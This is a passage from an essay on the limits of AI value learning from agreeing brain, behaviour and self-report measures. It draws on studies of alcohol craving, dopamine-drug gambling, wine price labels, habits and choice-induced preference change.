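The results also call for caution because this was a secondary analysis of a trial designed for another purpose, and it tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Splitting people into high and low scorers predicted relapse better than using their exact scores. Löfberg and colleagues suggest that risk may rise steeply above some threshold, but in a sample of 39 the difference could easily be due to chance. The high scorers also had more serious alcohol problems on one of the baseline interviews, and the relapse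 analysis did not adjust for this.

When the researchers added the craving questionnaire to the relapse analysis, the signature's effect weakened and was no longer statistically significant. The scan and the questionnaire may have been measuring the same craving. Löfberg and colleagues think the scan provides information that the questionnaire doesn't, because adding the questionnaire did not improve the predictions. Only nine people avoided heavy drinking, which is too few to tell which explanation is right.

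### Weaker agreement in other studies

Most other studies have found less agreement between brain activity and craving, or haven't reported any. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Are There Neural Overlaps of Reactivity to Illegal Drugs, Tobacco, and Alcohol*, reviewed scanning studies in which people with addictions looked at, heard or tasted reminders of drugs. Only nine of 51 studies reported a correlation between brain activity and craving. The average correlation was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. If researchers tend to leave out correlations near zero, the true average is lower.

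The individual results also conflict. Among the cocaine studies that Li and colleagues list, one with eight participants found a correlation of −0.68 between craving and activity in the amygdala and part of the cingulate cortex. Another, with 11 participants, found a correlation of 0.74 for the same regions.

More recently, Mahdavi‐Doost, Soleimani and colleagues (2025), in *Craving Prediction From fMRI Drug Cue Reactivity in Methamphetamine Use Disorder*, trained their own model on men in residential treatment. Its predictions correlated with craving ratings at 0.22 in cross-validation and at 0.11 in 11 men whose data they had set aside. That group was small and everyone rated craving on a coarse four-point scale, so the model may predict craving better than it appears to. But Mahdavi‐Doost and colleagues say correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 are typical in this field.

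Löfberg and colleagues' result is therefore at the strong end, and larger studies may well find a weaker correlation, which would reduce what a scan can add. If the invented smokers' brain scores had correlated with their self-reports at 0.22 instead of 0.42, and the self-report loading had stayed at 0.7, the brain loading would have been only about 0.3.

### What enrolling in treatment suggests

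But if the Swedish results hold up, a value learner that used agreement between the measures to judge how much people valued alcohol would conclude that the 20 high scorers valued it most. If it also did their shopping, it would buy the most wine for this group, even though 19 of them were about to relapse.

That looks like a serious mistake, because these people had joined a trial of a treatment meant to reduce heavy drinking, and the trial's title described them as treatment-seeking. Few people would come to a clinic on 15 weekdays to treat an urge they were happy to have.

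Still, enrolment doesn't prove that they rejected the urge. Some may have come because a spouse or employer insisted, and others may have wanted to drink less without losing their taste for drink altogether. Löfberg and colleagues don't report asking anyone whether they would give up the craving if they could, so there is no direct measure of endorsement to compare with the other scores. All 39 had enrolled, so enrolment can't show whether high scorers endorsed their craving more or less than low scorers.

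The brain, behaviour and self-report measures agree here because the behaviours measured were drinking and relapse. Coming to a clinic is also behaviour, and an analyst who counted attendance at treatment sessions instead might have concluded that the same people cared a great deal about not drinking. Whether behaviour agrees with the scans and questionnaires therefore depends partly on which behaviour the analyst picks.

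### Wanting without liking

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that people can crave something without enjoying it. If their account, which they call the incentive-sensitization theory, is right, a craving is not necessarily evidence of pleasure.

Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that brain pathways that use dopamine produce "wanting", the motivation to get a reward, but not liking, the pleasure of having it. In some vulnerable people, drugs make these pathways more reactive for a long time. The drug and reminders of it then become more compelling, but the person doesn't enjoy the drug any more than before.

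The quotation marks distinguish "wanting" from ordinary wanting. According to *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice*, ordinary wanting has a goal that the person could state, such as being sober for a daughter's wedding. "Wanting" depends more on cues, such as the sight of a bar, and on the current state of the brain's dopamine systems. It need not involve any conscious goal, as *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* points out, and it need not feel pleasant.

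Wanting and liking usually rise and fall together, so people seldom need to tell them apart. Addiction is the best-known exception. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, an addicted person's "wanting" can remain extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure.

This makes the ratings that Koban and colleagues used to build their signature harder to interpret. "How much do you want this?" is an everyday question, and a drinker who answers "very much" could be reporting a cue-triggered urge, a considered wish, the expectation of pleasure, or some mixture of these. A signature fitted to the answers will reflect whatever mixture people reported.

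Having the learner estimate liking instead of urges might be better, but people can enjoy something without endorsing it. If a drinker no longer enjoys drinking but can't stop thinking about it, the learner would have no reason to supply more alcohol. It would still have a reason if he enjoyed every glass but wanted to quit because of what drinking does to his family.

Theories that compete with Robinson and Berridge's attribute addiction to habit or poor impulse control, among other things, and some critics doubt that craving matters much in addiction. But a value learner has a problem as long as how much some people want something can differ from how much they like it, whether or not that explains addiction in general.

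### Gambling urges caused by Parkinson's drugs

We can only infer that craving caused the measures to agree in the Swedish drinkers. In some people with Parkinson's disease, doctors have good reason to think that a drug they prescribed caused the urge. The disease destroys neurons that make dopamine. Doctors treat it with L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine's receptors directly.

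Doctors first reported in 2000 that some patients on these drugs had begun to gamble compulsively. Clark and Dagher (2014) explain in *The role of dopamine in risk taking* that this was surprising because people with Parkinson's have a reputation for being cautious and uninterested in novelty. In one study of more than 3,000 patients, those taking an agonist had 2.72 times the odds of an impulse control disorder, a group of conditions that includes compulsive gambling, shopping and sexual behaviour.

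The gambling typically eases or stops when doctors reduce or withdraw the agonist. In one study, it stopped after doctors lowered the agonist dose and raised L-dopa enough to control patients' movements as well as before. This is like testing whether a nicotine patch lowers all three of a smoker's scores, except that here the doctors remove a cause of the urge.

*Dopaminergic Neurotransmission in Patients With Parkinson's Disease and Impulse Control Disorders* (Martini, Dal Lago and colleagues, 2018) is more cautious, reporting that the urges come and go with treatment "in some cases". It also notes that untreated patients have these disorders no more often than healthy people do, which suggests that the drugs cause them rather than the disease. However, a few patients have developed them on L-dopa alone, or before taking any medication.

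The evidence on behaviour and urges agrees, but the brain evidence depends on what researchers measure. Martini and colleagues pooled nine scanning studies of 117 patients with impulse control disorders and 175 without. Those with a disorder released more dopamine in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, when they gambled or saw reminders of rewards. This result came from only two small studies, with 40 patients between them. In another part of the striatum, patients with a disorder also had fewer of the transporter molecules that clear dopamine away, but the analysis found no clear difference in dopamine receptors.

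Studies of blood oxygen are harder to reconcile. Clark and Dagher describe one in which patients who gambled compulsively responded more strongly than other patients to pictures of gambling, including in the ventral striatum. But in two other studies, patients with impulse control disorders either had less activity there while taking risks or took more risks on an agonist while activity fell.

A single dose can have a similar effect in healthy people. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity*, Riba, Krämer and colleagues (2008) gave young men either a placebo or pramipexole, a dopamine agonist, and had them bet 5 or 25 cents at a time in a scanner. The 13 men with usable data chose the larger bet about equally often on the drug (49%) and the placebo (47%). After an unexpected win of 50 cents, they became more cautious on the placebo but not on the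 drug. Yet the brain's response to those wins was weaker on the drug, with a signal increase of 0.58% compared with 0.80% on the placebo.

Riba and colleagues suggest that people on the drug take bigger risks to make up for a muted response to winning. Clark and Dagher propose instead that the drug hides the dips in dopamine that normally follow disappointment, so people give too little weight to losses. They also warn that a lower blood-oxygen signal doesn't necessarily mean less dopamine. Wanting without liking might explain a strong response to reminders of gambling alongside a weak response to winning, but it doesn't easily explain the reduced activity while people take risks.

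A learner that used reactions to gambling pictures as its brain measure could therefore find that all three measures indicated that a patient valued gambling. If it used reactions to winnings instead, the brain measure might disagree with the other two. The patient's doctor knows that the urge appeared after a new prescription and may go away with it, but the learner would not find this out in either case.

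The fact that a drug caused a motive doesn't by itself show that the motive isn't the patient's own. If the same treatment gave a patient back the energy to tend a garden, hardly anyone would tell him that his interest in gardening wasn't really his. Yet the drug's role is a large part of why most people would say that a patient who starts gambling hasn't discovered a love of it. Patients who start gambling also tend to be more impulsive than other patients to begin with, and more likely to have a personal or family history of alcohol or drug abuse, so in some of them the drug may have strengthened an existing inclination. The gardener seems to differ from the gambler in being glad of the change.

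### Asking people whether they want the craving

An obvious objection is that the learner could ask people whether they endorse their cravings. If a drinker says that he badly wants a drink but wishes he didn't, the learner has the information it needs. A supporter of combining channels could add this question to the self-report measures, and the misleading agreement would disappear.

The learner should ask, and the answer will often be the most useful evidence it has. But asking this question already treats endorsement as the standard. "How much do you want this?" and "Do you want to want this?" both elicit self-reports, but answers to the second, like the smokers' answers about the pill, may not agree with the other measures. A learner that relied on agreement would then give them little weight. Anyone who trusts them more than answers to the first question gives special authority to people's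 attitudes to their own urges. That view is close to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's theory of second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires.

People also don't always answer such questions accurately. A patient may tell a doctor what he thinks the doctor wants to hear, and people with addictions sometimes have limited insight into their condition. Löfberg and colleagues give both as reasons for wanting brain-based measures. But the craving signature can't correct a doubtful answer about endorsement, because its developers fitted it to answers about wanting. Researchers could try to build a different signature from people's answers about which urges they would keep, but they would first have to decide that those were the answers worth predicting.

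## Wine with false price labels

An experiment can uncover a false belief, whereas asking people whether they endorse what they want will not. Researchers give participants the same product twice, change only what participants believe about it, and see which measures change. Wine suits this well because many people expect expensive wine to taste better and few notice when two glasses come from the same bottle.

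### Three wines at five prices

*Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment, in which 20 people tasted Cabernet Sauvignon through a tube while lying in an fMRI scanner. Participants believed they were trying five wines, priced at $5, $10, $35, $45 and $90 a bottle. The researchers used only three, presenting the $5 wine again as the $45 one and the $90 wine again as the $10 one. They told participants that the study was about how tasting time affects flavour, according to Stanford University's *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008).

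People rated the same wine as more pleasant when they thought it cost more. The higher price also increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that many neuroscientists think tracks how pleasant an experience is. When participants tasted the wines again eight weeks later, without prices, their ratings no longer differed.

A value learner that only watched people buy and drink wine could not easily have found this out. Suppose that W is how good a wine tastes to someone who knows nothing about it, and B is what the person believes it cost. Each channel's score might then be

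score_i = λ_i (W + βB) + error_i,

where β is the effect of believed price and λ_i is the channel's loading, as before. In a shop, W and B come in the same bottle, so the learner sees only their combined effect. Plassmann and colleagues kept W fixed and changed B. If β were zero, the average scores would have been the same under both labels, but the ratings and the brain activity both rose with the price.

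### What a €3 label does to a €12 wine

Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, repeated the experiment with more tastings per person and a comparison without labels. They recruited 54 people and had usable data from 30. They excluded most of the others for moving their heads. Each of the three wines sold for €12. On each trial, a screen showed a price of €3, €6 or €18, and a pump delivered a quarter of a teaspoon of wine. Participants swirled it for eight seconds, swallowed, and rated its pleasantness on a nine-point scale. Each person did this 108 times, and every wine appeared equally often at every price.

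The same wines received an average rating of 4.19 when labelled €3 and 5.21 when labelled €18. A week later, the same people tasted the wines without prices and gave them an average of 5.03. Compared with this blind tasting, the €3 label lowered ratings by about 0.8 points, while the €18 label raised them by only about 0.2, well within the margin of error.

That asymmetry is less certain than the one-point difference. The blind tasting took place outside the scanner, with larger sips and a slightly different question. If lying in a scanner lowers the rating of any wine by 0.3 points, then the cheap label lowered ratings by half a point and the expensive label raised them by half a point. The labels were also unequally far from the real price, since €3 is a quarter of it and €18 is one and a half times it.

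Another experiment found the opposite asymmetry. Nestle's *Study* (2021) summarises work by Christoph Patrick Werner and colleagues, who served 140 people a cheap, a mid-priced and an expensive wine. Tasters who didn't know the prices found all three about equally pleasant. A falsely high price made the cheap wine more pleasant, but labelling the expensive wine at a quarter of its real price had no effect, according to Decanter's *Higher wine price can enhance taste, says study*.

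The effect may also be less general than the wine studies suggest. *Pricey therefore good* reports six experiments with 2,842 people, mostly using products that earlier studies had not used. Higher prices always raised expectations, but they had no consistent effect on how much people liked the product after experiencing it. So a false belief about price can change how much people enjoy something, but a learner shouldn't assume it always does.

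Expertise may not protect people either. In *Impact of wine tasters' expectations on wine quality ratings and willingness-to-pay*, experienced tasters changed their evaluations of identical wines more than other people did after hearing about prices, ratings or reputation.

### How much of the effect the brain activity explains

Schmidt and colleagues used mediation analysis to test whether price affected pleasantness ratings partly through activity in the brain's valuation regions. This method splits the effect of one thing on another into a part that goes through an intermediate step and a part that doesn't.

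The analysis needs two estimates for each brain region. The first, a, is how much the higher price raises activity there. The second, b, is how much the rating rises with activity when the price stays the same. Multiplying them gives the part of the effect that goes through the region:

total effect = direct effect + a × b.

As an invented example, suppose the €18 label raises activity by 0.5 units, and each extra unit goes with 0.4 more points of pleasantness. The region then accounts for 0.2 points of the one-point difference, and other factors account for the remaining 0.8.

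People differ in both a and b, so the researchers also had to account for any correlation between them. If half the participants have a = 1 and b = 1, and the other half have zero for both, the product of the averages is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, but the average of each person's product is 0.5. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a valuation region that overlaps with the one in the 2008 study, people whose activity responded more to the price also tended to show a closer link between that activity and their ratings (r = 0.64).

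This region and two others, the ventral striatum and the anterior prefrontal cortex, each mediated part of the price's effect on ratings, but the price still affected ratings after the analysis accounted for these regions. None of the results passed the strictest correction for searching the whole brain, though they did pass a correction limited to the regions the researchers had chosen in advance.

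The mediation analysis also cannot establish that the activity affects the rating. Schmidt and colleagues controlled the labels, so they know that the labels caused the changes in activity and ratings, but they did not control the activity. If an €18 label makes people pay closer attention, and attention raises both the activity and the rating, b could be positive even though the activity has no effect on the rating.

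Motoki and Suzuki (2020), in *Extrinsic Factors Underlying Food Valuation in the Human Brain*, describe an experiment in which the Coke label made the drink more popular among people without damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The label did not change the preferences of people with such damage, so the region probably plays a causal part in at least some label effects.

These findings weaken the hope that brain data will correct for mistaken beliefs. A value learner would most naturally look for a value signal in the ventral striatum and ventromedial prefrontal cortex, and the false price seems to work partly through these regions.

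### Labels and what people will pay

Neither wine study measured choice. Schmidt and colleagues charged participants a tenth of the stated bottle price on half the trials, but participants couldn't refuse.

Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, measured choice without a scanner. He poured 53 people, mostly economists at Berkeley, two glasses of the same white wine, one from a bottle with its label and price showing and the other from a bottle in a paper bag. When the visible price was $5, only 26% preferred the wine from that bottle. When it was $50, 59% did, although with 18 people in that group this could easily be chance. Participants also said they would pay $2.19 less for the visible $5 wine than for the bagged one, and $4.78 more for the visible $50 wine. The $5 label had the larger effect on choices but the smaller effect on stated prices, so the size of the bias depends on how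 it is measured.

Goldstein's prices were real. His participants' mistake was to think that the bottles held different wines, which the forced choice between them encouraged.

The experiment that comes closest to covering all three kinds of measure used fair-trade labels. In *Effects of social sustainability signaling on neural valuation signals and taste-experience*, Enax, Krapp and colleagues (2015) showed 40 people pictures of 40 foods, such as coffee and rice, once with a fair-trade emblem and once without. Participants bid for each item from a €25 allowance, and the researchers later carried out a few of the bids. Participants did best to bid exactly what an item was worth to them, because the bid decided only whether they bought it, not what they paid.

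The emblem raised bids by about 39 cents and increased activity in the ventral striatum. Some of that activity could have been a response to a colourful logo, but activity in one part of the striatum was higher for products where the emblem had raised the person's bid more. Afterwards, 38 of the participants tasted the same supermarket chocolate from two plates, one supposedly fair-trade and the other conventional. They rated the "fair-trade" pieces as tastier, with a median of 6 out of 7 compared with 5.

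All three measures moved in the same direction, but not for the same product at the same time. The bids and scans recorded responses to pictures, and the ratings came from a separate tasting.

The reasons for the changes may also have differed. Someone who bids more for fair-trade coffee because she wants farmers to earn a decent living is acting on a belief about the product that may well be true and a concern she probably endorses. She would be mistaken, though, to think that one of two identical pieces of chocolate tastes better. A learner given only a higher bid, a stronger brain response and a better rating could not determine how much of the agreement came from her concern for farmers and how much from the mistake.

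Sörqvist, Hedblom and colleagues (2013), in *Who Needs Cream and Sugar When There Is Eco-Labeling?*, found the same mixture with two identical cups of coffee. Some participants preferred the taste of the cup labelled "eco-friendly" and would pay more for it. But as Enax and colleagues note, people were willing to pay more for the labelled cup even when they had preferred the other one, which suggests that they were paying for more than taste.

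Labels don't always move brain, behaviour and self-report measures together. Rramani, Barakat and colleagues (2022), in *Nutrition claims influence expectations about food attributes*, told people that some milk drinks were "protein-rich" and served the same drinks without that description. Before tasting, 39 participants said they would pay about 15 cents more for a protein-rich drink. They then rated the drinks as equally pleasant with and without the claim, and activity in a cluster reaching into the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, was lower when they tasted the drinks with the claim. The amount they would pay for the protein-rich drink depended on how filling they expected it to be, not on how they expected it to taste. A learner could at least have seen from these differences that its measures were picking up different things.

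### Did the label distort the pleasure or create it?

One interpretation of the wine results is that a false belief about the price distorted every measure. The wine was the same, so a person who rated it a point higher under one label was wrong about it, and any estimate based on their brain activity was wrong too.

Two of the researchers behind the 2008 experiment had a different view. One of them, Baba Shiv, told Stanford University that price "can actually affect real quality", because it changes people's experience of drinking the wine. By his account, people were right that they enjoyed the wine more when it had a higher price label.

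The brain scans give this some support. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008) asked why the researchers didn't simply ask people which wine they liked best. One answer is that participants might praise an expensive wine just to avoid looking ignorant, and a change in brain activity makes that explanation less likely. Still, Antonio Rangel, another of the researchers, told Caltech that it was hard to believe the experience hadn't changed, "but we don't have hard evidence for that".

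More recent studies found similar effects. In *The expectations humans have of a pleasurable sensation asymmetrically shape neuronal responses*, people who expected to dislike a hot sauce enjoyed it less, and their brains showed more of an activity pattern that other researchers had developed to detect pain. *Expectation Modulates Hedonic Experiences and Midbrain Responses to Sweet Flavor* reports that part of the midbrain responded more to artificial sweetener when people expected sugar. Both findings suggest that expectations affect more than what people say, but they won't persuade anyone who doubts that brain activity reveals pleasure.

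Rangel also argued that it makes sense for the brain to use price as a clue. Taste is a noisy signal, and combining it with other information gives a better estimate of how good something is. *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* describes the general idea that the brain keeps revising its expectations as new evidence comes in. Suppose a wine would be rated 5 out of 9 on taste alone and 7 on price alone. If the two clues are equally reliable, the best estimate is 6. If taste is three times as reliable as price, the best estimate is (3 × 5 + 7) / 4 = 5.5.

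This works only if price predicts what the drinker will like. Rangel thought people were right to believe it does. But Goldstein cites two studies in which ordinary drinkers did not prefer more expensive wines in blind tastings, and Werner's tasters found wines at three prices about equally pleasant. Price may be a better guide to what critics admire or what is scarce than to what most people enjoy.

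Rangel's argument also fits awkwardly with Shiv's. If price is a clue to quality, then quality is separate from price, and a false price leads to a wrong judgement even if relying on price is sensible. Shiv's claim is bolder, because if the price helps to make the wine good, the higher rating isn't an error.

More ratings, scans or bids would not show which of the two interpretations is right. A host might pour €3 wine from an €18 bottle. The guests say it is delicious, the pleasure regions of their brains respond, and several ask where they can buy it. Someone who thinks pleasure counts whatever its source will say the guests had a better evening. Someone who thinks pleasure resting on a false belief counts for less, or not at all, can accept every measurement and disagree. Informed-preference theories, which are based on what people would want if they knew the relevant facts, give the second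 person a reason not to treat the guests' wish to buy the wine as a guide to what they value.

One could also hold an intermediate position, that the guests' pleasure was real and worth having but gives them no good reason to spend another €15 on the same wine next week. A learner that buys the wine for them would have to act on one view, because it has to order one bottle or the other.

### Which rating is the right one

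No label influenced the blind rating of 5.03, so it helps to explain the low rating at €3. It indicates that the low rating came mostly from the label and that the wines themselves were not especially disliked, but it does not show that 5.03 is the true rating.

But a blind taster just has less information than other people. Schmidt and colleagues' wines really cost €12, which a fully informed drinker would know. The researchers never tested a €12 label, so nobody knows what rating it would have produced. That rating might have been higher than 5.03, because Goldstein's results suggest that true prices can also change preferences.

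To predict how much someone will enjoy a bottle at dinner with the label in view, the learner should use the rating they gave with the label showing, but to compare the liquids themselves, it should use the blind rating. Neither rating shows whether the learner should aim for the most enjoyment at dinner or the best liquid at the price.

For some products, relying on the blind rating would be a mistake. A blind tasting of chocolate stops the false belief that fair-trade chocolate tastes better from affecting the rating, but it also excludes everything the buyer knows about how the farmers live. If she buys fair-trade chocolate for the farmers' sake, a learner that relied on the blind tasting would switch her to the cheaper bar and wrongly record that she had lost nothing.

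## Habits and past choices that self-reports come to match

People partly work out what they like from what they do, so their answers can come to match a habit that no longer serves any purpose of theirs. The value learner then loses the warning it would have had if they had kept up the habit but said they no longer cared about its outcome.

### Making the outcome unwanted

Doing something often doesn't make it a habit in the technical sense. Someone might buy the same sandwich every day because she thinks about lunch each morning and wants that sandwich. Psychologists distinguish habits from such choices with a test called outcome devaluation. They train a response that earns a reward, make the reward unwanted, and see whether the response persists, as a habit would.

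*Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by the psychologist Christopher Adams. Animals learned to press a lever for food, and Adams then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. He then tested them at the lever without giving them food, so they couldn't learn anything new about what pressing would bring. Animals with moderate training pressed less. After long training, rats in such experiments keep pressing even though they no longer want the food, which suggests that the lever and its surroundings trigger the response.

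Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty ran a human version with 32 people who enjoyed both chocolate and corn chips (*A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, 2009). Participants fasted for at least six hours, then lay in an fMRI scanner and pressed a button as often as they liked whenever an abstract pattern appeared. One pattern meant they could win M&Ms and another meant Fritos. A reward became available every ten seconds on average, however fast they pressed. One group trained for two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other for 12 sessions over three days.

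Participants then ate one of the foods until it was no longer pleasant, and returned to the scanner for three minutes in which pressing earned nothing. The one-day group pressed less for the food they had just eaten, but the three-day group kept pressing for it, even though their ratings of it had fallen about as much.

Before anyone ate their fill, the two groups pressed at similar rates, and in both groups the nucleus accumbens responded when they won. A value learner with only this data would have found people who liked the food, worked for it and had a brain response to getting it, whether or not the pressing had become a habit.

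Scans over the three days showed part of the posterior putamen, a region deep in the brain, responding more and more strongly when a pattern appeared. Two of the brain's valuation regions, the nucleus accumbens and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, showed no clear change with training. The final test was too short to produce usable scans, so the study can't show how any of these regions responded once participants no longer wanted the food.

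### Five failures in the laboratory

The behavioural result may not be reliable. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to strengthen habits by training people for longer. In two of them, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks or loud noises, and the researchers then disconnected one shock electrode or removed one earpiece. Another used imaginary coins, some of which lost their value in a "stock market crash".

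The last two attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment outside the scanner, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. In New York, the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times during training and the one-day group about 1,900 times, yet both cut back on the unwanted food by similar amounts. In each city, the data were about four times as likely under a model in which extra training made no difference to this reduction as under one in which it did (Bayes factors of 3.96 in New York and 3.71 in Amsterdam).

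These failures don't show that people lack habits. Many participants still pressed for the unwanted food to some degree, possibly from a habit that even the short training had produced. De Wit and colleagues also note that the noise and stress of the scanner may have made Tricomi's participants rely more on habit, and that the replications reminded people every day that they needn't press for food they didn't want. In a diary study they cite, a new habit took 66 days to form on average. But the replications had 115 participants in total, against the 31 that Tricomi and colleagues analysed, so it is doubtful that three days of button-pressing reliably creates a habit.

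The test can also lead researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that this will happen if researchers don't devalue the outcome enough. Someone who has eaten a bowl of corn chips but would still eat a few more has a reason to keep pressing for them.

### Stale popcorn

Researchers can avoid the difficulty of creating habits by studying existing ones. Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave 98 people at a campus cinema a box of popcorn each to eat during 15 minutes of film trailers. The popcorn was either an hour or a week old. Another 60 people got the same two kinds of popcorn in a meeting room, where they watched music videos. Everyone later rated the popcorn and said how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

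In the cinema, people who rarely ate popcorn there ate about 30 percentage points less of the box when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh. Regular popcorn eaters finished about 63% of the box either way, according to the researchers. Their estimates show regulars eating ten points less of the stale popcorn, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the meeting room, regulars ate 23 points less when the popcorn was stale. Regulars disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. Its average rating was 2.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for fresh.

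A second experiment kept all 89 participants in the cinema but gave them boxes with a handle, which left only one hand free for eating. As before, regulars who used their usual hand ate as much stale popcorn as fresh. Those who had to use the other hand ate about 13 points less of the stale popcorn, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.063).

Neither experiment is conclusive alone. The meeting-room volunteers answered flyers, while the others were about to see a film, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The key results in both experiments were also only modestly significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.029). The similar effects of changing the room and changing the hand are more persuasive, because the two changes have little in common except that they interrupt a routine.

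Here, the habit showed up in self-reports because Neal and colleagues asked people about the popcorn they had just eaten. In a pilot study, they had asked 22 people why they ate popcorn at the cinema, and 17 said it tasted good or gave a similar reason. That may well be true of fresh popcorn. But a learner that asked only this general question would conclude that the regulars ate for the taste, and taste doesn't explain why they ate so much popcorn they disliked.

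### Inferring a preference from behaviour

In the 1960s, the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory to explain such answers. He argued that when people's feelings about something are weak or unclear, they judge their own attitude much as an observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. In Bem's example, a man asked whether he likes brown bread replies that he must, because he is always eating it. His wife could have given the same answer for the same reason.

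The circumstances matter because people can discount an action that has an obvious outside cause. If a doctor had ordered the man to eat brown bread, the man wouldn't take eating it as a sign that he liked it. A habit has an outside cause too, such as the sight of the bread bin, but he is unlikely to notice that cause.

Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How people know their risk preference*, studied two German surveys in which 3,493 people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Most then explained what they had been thinking of when they answered. They mostly mentioned their own experiences and behaviour, and a minority compared themselves with others. Among those who named a recognisable risk, 53% clearly described risks they had taken and 2% risks they had avoided. Most of the other answers were unclear.

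Nine readers then tried to guess people's ratings from these notes, which were typically about ten words long. Their average guesses correlated with the real ratings at 0.27. That is modest, but it suggests that the remembered actions had some bearing on the rating. (How such ratings compare with actual gambles is a separate matter.)

Arslan and colleagues also found that people don't simply count up what they have done. In one survey, only 9% of those who listed a recent risk said it had clearly not been worth taking, compared with 26% for gambling. They argue that people take regret, need and circumstances into account, which an observer can't easily see. Someone who borrowed recklessly to pay for a parent's operation may not think of himself as a risk-taker. On this view, self-reports can reflect past behaviour but also correct for cases where that behaviour is a misleading guide to someone's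 attitude to risk.

But people can make that correction for a habit only if they notice that it is one, and Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, found that they often don't. In one study, 112 American college students recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours for a week. According to *Wake up and smell the habit* (Miller, 2022), a report from the researchers' university, the students had said that tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. In their records, habit was just as strong an influence as tiredness.

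The other study created the habit in 809 adults. Participants recalled a good, bad or neutral memory, then practised pressing keys. When the researchers asked them to stay and help with more trials, those who had practised the "no" key more were more likely to refuse. Participants tended to attribute their decision to their mood, though the key practice had affected it far more. Paying people for accurate explanations didn't remove the error, and they also made it when explaining other people's decisions.

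*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* suggests one possible reason is that planning takes conscious attention, so people remember doing it, while a habit can select an action without their awareness.

Mazar and Wood asked people to explain their behaviour, not to say how much they valued coffee. A student who thinks she drinks coffee because she needs it would plausibly also rate it as important, but that is a further inference.

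The effect on agreement could be substantial even if people rely on their behaviour only a little. Suppose that liking and behaviour are completely unrelated, as they might be for a strong habit, and that each has a variance of 1. People form their reports like this:

report = 0.7 × liking + 0.3 × behaviour.

The self-report has a variance of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.76. It therefore correlates with liking at 0.7 / 0.76 = 0.92, which would make it an excellent measure of liking. It also correlates with behaviour at 0.3 / 0.76 = 0.39, but that agreement comes entirely from people observing themselves, not from a common cause.

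### Liking something because you chose it

A single choice may change a later rating. In a design the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having turned down something one likes, but Bem's theory predicts the same result.

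Tali Sharot and colleagues reported in 2009 that after people chose between holiday destinations, activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, differed more between the chosen and rejected places than it had before. If the finding holds, one choice can bring both ratings and brain signals into line with behaviour.

In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that Brehm's design would produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, so people seldom like two items equally even when they give them the same rating. Suppose a woman gives two posters 7 out of 10, when her true liking is 6.6 for one and 7.4 for the other. She will probably choose the one she likes more. If she does, her second ratings will on average be 7.4 for the chosen poster and 6.6 for the rejected one, so the chosen poster seems to have gained 0.4 points and the rejected one to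 have lost 0.4.

If she always picks the poster she likes more, an average gap of 0.8 points opens up. If she picks it only 80% of the time, the average gap is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 points. In both cases, the choice has only revealed a preference that the first rating did not capture.

*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) confirmed this with simulated participants whose true preferences never changed. Across 10,000 runs, ratings of chosen items still rose relative to those of rejected ones. Easy choices, between an item people liked and one they didn't, produced almost no shift. Researchers had taken that difference between hard and easy choices as a sign of dissonance, but the artefact produces it as well. Izuma and Murayama warn that brain measures of preference have the same weakness, so ratings and scans could agree that a preference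 had changed when it hadn't.

A blind choice is one way to answer the objection, because existing preferences can't guide it. In *I Choose, Therefore I Like* (2013), which built on a design by Sharot and colleagues, 20 people chose blindly between two faces they had rated equally. Their ratings of the chosen face still rose, while their ratings of the other face did not change significantly.

Another way to test whether choosing changes ratings is to add a control condition in which people choose only after rating everything twice. Their choice still reveals an existing preference, but it comes too late to influence the ratings. Koster, Duzel and Dolan (2015), in *Action and Valence Modulate Choice and Choice-Induced Preference Change*, made this comparison with photographs and found that choosing before the second rating did shift people's ratings. Izuma and colleagues (2010) also used a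 control condition and reported that a choice changed both ratings and activity in the striatum.

The effect therefore seems real, though the older experiments can't show how large it is. A 2021 meta-analysis of the improved designs, cited in Voigt's *Where do our preferences come from?* (2022), reached the same conclusion. Voigt adds that the change lasts only when people remember what they chose, and *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014) also links it to memory. This fits Bem's theory, since people can't draw conclusions from a choice they have forgotten. These experiments may also apply better to deliberate choices than to routines, because people barely notice their routines.

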